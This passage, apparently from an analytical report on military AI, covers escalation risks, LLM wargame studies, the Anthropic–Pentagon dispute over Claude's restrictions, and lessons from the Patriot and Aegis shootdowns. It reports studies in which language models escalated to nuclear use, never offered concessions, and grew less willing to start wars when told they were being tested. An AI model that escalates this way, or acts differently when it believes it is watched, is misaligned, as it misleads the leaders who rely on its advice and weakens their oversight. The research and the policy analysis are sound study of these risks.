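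Just Security, which described the update as pending in July, recommends tighter definitions. CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This could extend the directive to software that only recommends targets, which the Geneva definition would not do. Congress could also settle part of the question by law, through the Senate rules the Arms Control Association has described.

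### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is also reorganising. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Each service would set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

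Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the timetable for setting up the command. Officials were to tell the services by 4 December to create career fields for robotics and are to consult Congress by the end of the month. They plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and want the command to begin operating by 1 October. A new command of this kind needs legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt on whether Congress will pass it. If Congress doesn't, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

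The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and to win the "cost exchange", for example by destroying an expensive tank with a cheap drone. The mission statement that Vincent quotes doesn't specify who decides what the drones attack. A single headquarters could improve targeting decisions by giving every drone unit the same training and the same rules for when a drone loses its communications link. But if its leaders judge success by the number of drones in service, they will have little reason to slow down for better tests.

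### Allies and China

Allied armies describe mission command differently. In a comparison by Hepworth and colleagues, the principles of Australia, Britain and the US Army include commander's intent, while NATO's emphasise unity of effort and decentralised execution. Only Australia's include verification, which may be the most useful principle when the subordinate is an AI system.

Military policies on AI differ. Britain's 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Australia has described a system of control that begins with law and design and continues through testing, training and certification. NATO adopted principles for responsible AI in 2021, including responsibility and accountability, and Devitt considered its strategy the strongest international commitment of its kind. These policies leave officers a great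 deal of discretion.

China publishes much less about its doctrine. In 2018 it supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that a weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria implausible. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little. Chinese commanders share leadership of their units with political commissars, under Communist Party committees. Software that lets senior leaders watch every unit may therefore appeal to the party even more than to Western generals.

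### Two standards in one coalition

Suppose two allies fight under one headquarters, whose software nominates 60 targets, six of them wrong. Each ally receives 30 targets, including three wrong ones. The first attacks a target if its commander finds the software's file on it convincing. The second also requires an independent source.

The second ally's check catches two of its three mistaken targets, but also holds back four real ones for which no independent source exists. The second ally returns these six to headquarters, which passes them to the first ally because that ally has aircraft free. A third of the six are wrong, compared with a tenth of the original 60, but their files look the same as before. If the first ally attacks all six, the second ally's check will not have prevented any mistaken attacks.

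Coalitions often let each country refuse missions for its own forces, a right known as a "red card". A refusal keeps that country's pilots out of an attack it considers wrong, but does not stop an ally from carrying it out. A better rule would attach the reason for the refusal to the mission file and require the next commander to respond to it.

Sharing intelligence raises a similar problem. If the second ally's drone filmed the truck, its government may fear sharing the blame for a bad strike and withhold the video. The first ally then wouldn't see the men unloading flour. The allies could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum standard of evidence for any target that software nominates. A high minimum would let some launchers escape, so the country under rocket fire will probably want a lower one.

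### Setting limits before the options appear

Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that final approval comes too late, and that limits set by humans must shape the options earlier. The strike beside the bakery supports their argument, because the options had been narrowed to one truck before the commander saw them. A rule that software may not nominate a vehicle in a town unless there is an independent source would have stopped the nomination before it reached her. Doctrine could also require the staff to present at least one alternative to an attack.

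Setting limits before software searches for options transfers authority from the commander to whoever writes the limits, perhaps a staff officer far from the operation. A limit that is too strict may also remove the best option before anyone sees it. Commanders should therefore approve the limits themselves before the search begins, and be able to ask which options the software excluded.

Final approval is still necessary because the facts can change after the commander sets the limits. If she approves a search on Monday and families move into the cellar of a targeted building on Tuesday, someone has to check again before a strike on Wednesday.

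## Can political leaders keep control of a war fought at machine speed?

A government may end up in a war it did not want even if its commanders check every strike properly. Strategic control is the ability of political and military leaders to keep the use of force tied to their aims and to limit or stop it. AI can weaken this control in three ways. Automated defences may react to each other before anyone can step in, AI advice may push leaders towards escalation, and a company may control software that the army cannot do without.

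### Escalation that nobody chose

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) treats speed as an advantage because a force that acts first can narrow its opponent's choices. But Annett also says that faster decisions leave political leaders fewer chances to intervene.

This could go wrong if, for example, two neighbouring countries, Blue and Green, had automated air defences, and each government had approved its own rules in advance but did not know the other's.

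| Time | What happens | The rule that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Wind blows a Blue surveillance drone across the border | None (an accident) |
| 0:20 | Green shoots it down | Green may destroy any drone in its airspace |
| 0:50 | Blue jams the radar that guided Green's missile | Blue may jam any radar used against its aircraft |
| 1:30 | Green takes the jamming for the start of an air raid and shoots down two drones on Blue's side of the border | Green may attack aircraft near the border during a raid |
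| 2:30 | Blue destroys the missile battery and kills its crew | Blue may destroy any battery that fires into its airspace |
| 4:00 | Green bombs the base that launched the attack | Green may strike the source of any attack on its soil |

Blue's president hears about the stray drone in the fifth minute, after each country has bombed the other. No software has malfunctioned, and each government could defend each of its rules, but neither would have chosen to bomb its neighbour over a drone that drifted in the wind.

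A conflict can also escalate when both sides try to reply in kind. Suppose each side means to use exactly as much force as it suffered, but its software overestimates its losses by 20%. Each reply is then 1.2 times as strong as the last, and the tenth is about six times as strong as the original attack (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). At 20 seconds per reply, this takes less than four minutes. If leaders spent two hours approving each reply, it would take 20 hours, which might give them time to contact each other.

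Annett proposes adjusting human control as the danger changes. Machines would act under supervision when speed matters most, and people would approve actions that commit a country to a larger conflict. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide when to switch, and at machine speed that decision can also come too late. It is safer to set the rules for switching in advance. Blue could let its software jam radars and shoot down incoming missiles, but require a minister's approval for any strike on Green's soil. The chain above would then stop after 90 seconds. However, if the raid is real, Blue may lose more aircraft while it waits for the minister.

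### Does faster analysis buy leaders time?

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning systems argue that it can give leaders more time to think by recognising a missile launch sooner. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this, because leaders have less than 30 minutes and would have to spend part of that time checking the machine. Even a very accurate system will sometimes raise a false alarm, and it may make mistakes that no human observer would make. If officers cannot see why it raised an alarm, they need longer to work out what it has detected.

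Checking is essential because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over ten million days, it would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms would be real. If a second, independent system with the same record confirmed an alarm, the chance of a real attack would rise to 99%. If both systems used the same satellites or software, the confirmation would be much weaker evidence.

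Whether AI gives leaders more time to decide depends on how long it takes to check the AI's assessment. Suppose a missile takes 28 minutes to arrive and leaders need the last five to send orders. Without AI, officers take ten minutes to assess the warning, which leaves 13 for the decision. With AI, the assessment takes one minute. Leaders then have 16 minutes to decide if checking the assessment takes six minutes, but only ten if it takes 12.

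Amoroso and colleagues do not measure how long such checks take, so they show only that the gain is uncertain. Warnings from older systems need checking too. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a computer's report of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Software that gathered such evidence could speed up the check.

AI is more likely to give leaders more time in slower crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis lasted 43 hours in total. Software that translated messages or compared reports could have helped the advisers, and they would have had time to check its work.

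Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). But these promises, like the US Senate's proposed ban on AI launch decisions, barely address the advice a machine may give people before they decide.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have tested such advice by having language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model played all eight countries in each game and chose from 27 actions over 14 turns. Five models each played ten games from each of three starting points. All five escalated early, and none became significantly more peaceful later. When the game began in peace, GPT-3.5's average escalation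 score rose from about 10 to 26, on a scale where a violent attack counts for 28 points and a nuclear one for 60. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of both GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions.

That study had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. In its game, American and Chinese vessels face each other near Taiwan, and a new American AI weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did; the figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Two of the models were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. The models also played much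 the same way when told to represent pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", so they were poor substitutes for a cabinet whose members disagree. Telling the experts that the weapon was more or less accurate had no detectable effect on their choices, although 48 teams may be too few to reveal a small one.

Payne's games used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all now old models, as the leaders of two nuclear powers in crisis. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

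| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended, just as Green could not tell that Blue's drone had drifted. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme steps in both games. In one, it had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited, and the accident turned them into all-out war.

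In Payne's war games, deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate against other models was zero without a deadline and 75% with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

The models sometimes reduced the violence but never made a concession. Eight of the 30 available actions, ranging from a minimal concession to complete surrender, went unused in all 21 games. This may matter more to a political leader than the nuclear strikes, because she would probably notice and question a strike but may not notice that an adviser never proposes a concession.

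### Why the results differ so much

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on a much larger set of questions and found far less nuclear use. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country and the wording. Each model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but every model chose to use them in less than 2%.

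Part of the gap comes from how the two studies count. Payne counts games, which lasted almost 16 turns on average. If turns were independent, a model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon in each turn would use one in about 28% of 16-turn games, still well below Payne's 64% to 86%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the games themselves. Payne's models faced an opponent who kept escalating, and each game had a winner, which may have encouraged them to fight on.

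Jensen and colleagues also found that a model's five answers to the same escalation question all matched only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff that asks once and passes on the answer would not know how easily it could have been different. The answers also varied by country. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

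Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese. In Chupilkin's experiment, models were less willing to start a war when told that they were being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average willingness fell from 27 out of 100 to almost zero. Civilian deaths also moved up the models' ranking of factors, mainly because the models gave less weight to the chance of success and public support at home, as they did not consistently give more weight to civilian deaths.

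Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as good news. They reran Rivera and colleagues' peaceful scenario with a small model with little safety training. Making its answers less random cut its average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about ways to reduce tension before acting cut the score by 57% and ended its use of nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

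Their result shows that some of this behaviour is easy to change, at least in one model. But they did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, and a model told to avoid escalation might also recommend backing down when a leader would want to stand firm. The result also means that whoever writes the instructions can change the advice. If a staff officer adds or deletes a sentence about reducing tension, the president may receive a different recommendation without knowing why.

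None of these studies can show how likely a real war is. Real leaders have allies, generals and families, and can ask for more information or wait until morning. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a sample of escalation questions, the models did so 19% of the time. Companies have since released newer models, and an army's system would have its own instructions and documents. Most importantly, no human leader in these studies received a model's advice and decided whether to follow it.

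Wargames are a good way to find faults that an army can then look for in its own system. Before a crisis, a staff could ask its model the same question many times in different words and report how much the answers vary. It could also require every set of options to include a pause and a concession. The staff could do both without knowing how often a model would start a nuclear war.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

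A government may also lack full control over the software its forces rely on. The clearest case is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history that both sides accept. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms always ruled out two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

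In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

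Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* reports that Hegseth quickly signed a deal with a competitor, OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use". The war against Iran began on 28 February, and US forces used Claude in it through Maven.

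The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She found that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are in national security systems, and that the government had largely stopped claiming otherwise. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

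On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes the different results to differences between the two laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude not to do certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive.

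MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over whether their contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. The court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over a contract term, not over its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

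The rulings seem to contradict each other about what Anthropic can do because they concern different powers. The company cannot alter a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it can train the next version to refuse certain tasks. A government health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had already met such refusals in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The California ruling records that Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

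Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

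### The June order

While the courts were considering the case, the president changed the rules for all suppliers. The White House memorandum of 5 June, which also ordered the revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also calls for faster access to the best models from several suppliers, so that no single company becomes indispensable.

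A ban on switching systems off during an operation is easy to justify, because if a supplier disabled an air defence system during an attack, people could die before anyone found a replacement. But some models openly refuse certain requests from the day the army buys them, and the order does not specify whether such a refusal counts as preventing use. If it does, an army could have to reject models trained to refuse plainly unlawful requests, such as requests for advice on attacking civilians. Under the approval rule, a supplier that discovers its model mistakes schools for barracks would have to wait for permission to fix it, so the government needs someone who can give that permission quickly.

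### Elected leaders and the right to refuse

The case for elected control is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter technology is an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm. A company that sets good limits on the use of its software today might set bad ones under its next owner. For instance, it might refuse to let the software help defend an ally because it wants to sell to that ally's enemy.

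But the supplier often knows best where its product fails. Amodei's objection to autonomous warfare was partly a warning about reliability, and a government that punishes such warnings will hear fewer of them. Refusing to sell something is also different from commanding an army. Anthropic said that it had never objected to particular operations and that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon. And if machines replace soldiers who could have refused an order, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks left. It is a weak one, because a government can turn to a competitor, as the Pentagon did within days.

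Much of the conflict between supplier and government can be resolved by considering when the supplier refuses. Before a contract is signed, a company should be free to state its limits, and a government free to buy elsewhere. Once forces depend on the software, a sudden refusal can lead to deaths, so the supplier should give the forces enough notice to replace it. The case is harder when a government starts using software for something the contract forbids and asks the company to keep supplying it. Suing would be too slow to stop the use, and withdrawing the software could endanger soldiers who had no part in the decision.

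### Who controls the model?

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, offer a way to separate the powers involved. They define decision sovereignty as the state's control over six parts of a decision that uses AI. Applied to the dispute over Claude, the six parts look like this:

| Part | What it settles | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What the model's output may be used for | Disputed: the contract barred two uses, and the Pentagon wanted to decide within the law |
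| Version | When a new model replaces the old one | Anthropic trained new versions but could not alter one already in use |
| Constraints | What the model refuses, and when a case goes to someone senior | Shared: Anthropic trained some limits into the model, and the military could add its own rules |
| Routing | Which model or person handles each task | Not part of the dispute |
| Audit | Who can see the records | Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude |
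| Action | Who gives final approval | The military |

The table helps show that Anthropic never had the authority to approve or reject a strike. Its influence came from the contract and training. But Wei and Shu point out that a supplier can shape the options even when a person has the final say, by changing what the model will analyse, updating it without notice or threatening to withdraw. Over time, officers may also get used to one model's limits and stop asking for what it doesn't offer.

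Wei and Shu's solution is to treat models as replaceable parts. The state would own the software around them, which would send out tasks, apply the rules, keep the records and require a person's approval before any action with serious consequences. They would judge a purchase by whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. This is good advice, although they have not tested their design in an experiment.

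Replacing an AI model can change the advice leaders receive, even if the new model fits the same system. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, one model chose nuclear threats or strikes almost three times as often as another. An army that switched suppliers overnight would keep its legal authority over the system but might get more aggressive advice. It would need to test the new model before a crisis and tell leaders how the advice differs.

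Decision sovereignty also treats the state as one actor, although a president, a legislature and the courts may want different limits. If the executive controls all six parts, it can remove a limit as easily as it can impose one. Congress could settle the disputed uses by passing a law that states when the military may use AI for lethal autonomous attacks or for surveillance of Americans. Elected officials would then set the limits, and neither a company nor a defence secretary could change them alone.

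## What keeps human judgement from becoming a formality?

Congress can require a person to approve every strike, but that person also needs the time, training and standing to refuse one. Those depend on how an armed force operates day to day. The American military has decades of experience with this problem from two air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help to tell friends from enemies and can launch interceptors without waiting for a person to approve.

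### Patriot in Iraq

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. In early April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired at 11 targets in that campaign, so 18% of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage.

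The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many causes. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had failed, probably without warning its crew. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second friend-or-foe check, and its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The battery's crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide, although Hawley puts it at under ten seconds. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

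The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Largely automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack but is a poor fit when many friendly aircraft are flying.

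In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that after the Tornado's loss, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. When a false missile track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F/A-18. The officer could have prevented the launch but either did not know or did not remember what the order would do.

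An Army board recommended a reprimand for that officer. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but nobody built this into operator training. The Army had also put inexperienced people in key posts and relied on what its investigators called "rote drills".

### Aegis and the Vincennes

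Did the Navy do better? Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the two services. The systems have very similar settings, from manual identification to automatic firing that a person can halt, but the services used them differently:

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
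| Preferred decision-maker | The system, with automatic engagement as the default | The crew |
| Identifying a track | Often left to the software | Several qualified sailors take part, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that friend-or-foe equipment can fail |

The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar technology but give people very different roles. It is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. The Navy manual quoted in the comparison dates from 1991, three years after the Navy's own disaster. Even under that manual, crews are to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if it gives no correct friend-or-foe reply and time is short.

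In that disaster, on 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. A sailor had reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter after wrongly linking it to a military friend-or-foe code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had left. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

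In the last half-minute before the decision, another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser repeated this without looking at the console in front of him. The investigators suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which the crew fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. They judged the ship's training adequate, so trained people and a preference for human decisions did not prevent the airliner from being shot down.

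Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but the investigation contradicts this. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew did not overrule a correct identification, but they did ignore correct data showing that the aircraft was climbing. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, saw the same aircraft and judged it no threat to his own ship, partly because of its course and because he detected no fighter radar.

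*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on the system's design. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, urged the company to make the Aegis display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not add this, so sailors had to compare altitudes taken at different times, sometimes on scratch pads. The Navy's report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. A better display might well have prevented the mistaken altitude report, but the adviser could also have caught the error by glancing at his console.

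Three shootings are too few to rank the two services, but in each case the people who could have stopped the launch relied on a label or report that nobody had checked against a second source. Any headquarters would therefore benefit from naming one person whose only job is to look for evidence against the label.

### How many reviewers?

Checking takes time, and an army can work out in advance how many people it needs:

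reviewers = targets per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer has

If software proposes 100 targets a day and each should get 30 minutes of review, the army needs 50 hours of review a day, or seven people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, the time reported from Gaza, one person could review all 100 in about 33 minutes.

The army needs at least seven people, or 13 if meals, briefings and rest take up half of each shift. If all 100 targets arrive within the same two hours and need decisions by the end of that time, it needs 25.

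Even a large campaign would not need an enormous staff to review its targets. The war on Iran reportedly averaged about 340 targets a day, and spending half an hour on each would take 22 full-time reviewers. The first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 63 reviewers, or fewer if they had started a week earlier. Qualified people may be scarce, but these numbers are small for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day.

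Commanders can also use the formula to set a daily limit on targets. Seven reviewers with half an hour per target can handle 112 targets a day. If the software proposes 400, the commander must find more reviewers, leave 288 targets for later or openly accept that some reviews will take less than half an hour. The half hour is useful only if reviewers can see something besides the software's file, such as fresh video.

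### Rewarding approvals and protecting refusals

A reviewer with half an hour may still approve everything if her superiors count approvals. Suppose trainers hide five mistaken targets among 95 good ones. One officer approves 98 and catches one mistake. Another approves 80, catches all five mistakes and wrongly rejects 15 good targets. A commander who counts approvals will promote the first officer, while one who counts only the mistakes caught will encourage officers to reject everything. A fair measure has to weigh both kinds of error, which again means deciding how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target.

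The case for changing these rewards rests mostly on history, such as the American body counts in Vietnam and the accounts of officers in Gaza whose superiors judged them by output. Nobody has published an experiment in which real targeting staffs worked under different rewards. An army could run such an experiment cheaply in an exercise.

There is better evidence that people find it easier to refuse when others do. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 of 40 participants went on to the strongest shock. When two actors posing as participants refused to continue, only four of 40 went that far. The participants were civilians in a laboratory, but the result may explain why the lone officer on the Vincennes who mentioned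 a commercial aircraft had so little effect. A second reviewer who records a view before hearing the first reviewer's could help, as long as neither works for the person who wants the strike.

American service members must refuse plainly unlawful orders, and US law protects those who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Neither rule gives much protection to a reviewer who merely thinks the evidence is weak. Her superior can move her to another job without calling it a punishment. Armies could require a written reason for removing a reviewer and have someone outside the unit read it. They could also let a reviewer send a disputed target up the chain of command without her commander's permission. That would slow some good strikes, and a few officers would abuse it.

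### Lawyers who can say no

Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The workload formula applies to these advisers too. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 100 targets a day would take three lawyers working eight-hour shifts.

*Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010) draws on law professor Laura Dickinson's interviews with US military lawyers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. It suggests that lawyers had more influence when they worked closely with the troops, had their own chain of command and believed strongly in the rules. The evidence comes largely from the lawyers themselves, who may overrate their influence. A lawyer who lives with the unit hears about a strike early enough to change it, but is also more likely to want the unit to succeed. A separate chain of command helps because someone other than the unit's commander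 decides on the lawyer's promotion.

Military lawyers' independence depends on political leaders. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want military lawyers to act as roadblocks. An elected government is entitled to choose its senior officers, but a junior lawyer who hears of this may become more cautious about advising against a strike than about approving one.

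### Practising on the machine's mistakes

Rare errors are hard to notice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a particular kind of object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer whose software is nearly always right is also looking for something rare. Airport security services deal with this by adding false images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners see.

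Targeting staffs could plant mistakes in their target files, such as a school listed among barracks, as long as a technical block prevents a planted target from ever reaching a weapon. In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with help from software. Those who had experienced the software's failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but were still at risk of following bad advice. The participants were not soldiers, and Kahn and colleagues, who tested West Point cadets, say there is still little research of this kind in military settings.

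Patriot shows how hard such training is to keep up. After the Iraq shootings, the Defense Science Board called for exercises with "unbriefed surprises". By Hawley's account, the Army added cases like those from Iraq to the training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. When tests departed from the script, crews still made similar mistakes. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

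### Independent tests and honest reports

Tests can also be too easy. Congressional auditors examined the Aegis trials shortly before the Vincennes disaster. According to *Machine Failing*, crews on the test ranges could work out the general direction, timing and type of the next threat. Such a test measures how well crews respond to an attack they expect, not how well they handle something unexpected, such as an airliner appearing in the middle of a battle.

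The timing of tests also matters. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon certify autonomous weapons before it awards a contract, because the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Experience with Aegis and Patriot supports this, since users found faults when it was too late or too expensive to redesign the systems. But a single certificate would not be enough for software that changes every few months. *Machine Failing* recommends involving operators throughout development, so that engineers can correct a confusing screen before the system is used in battle. An army could do both, with a strict test before purchase and shorter tests after each update.

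Users also need to hear about faults quickly. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A rounding error in the software's timekeeping had grown while the computer ran, reaching about a third of a second after 100 hours. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched in the wrong place. According to congressional auditors, Israeli users had already reported the problem, and the Army had warned its units about "very long" running times without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

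Civil aviation offers a model for reporting mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence and, in most cases, avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. The program shows that people will report their own mistakes when they have some protection, though it is hard to prove how many crashes it has prevented. The incident repository proposed in the Senate will need to offer similar protection to people who report, or it may contain mostly failures that were too obvious to hide.

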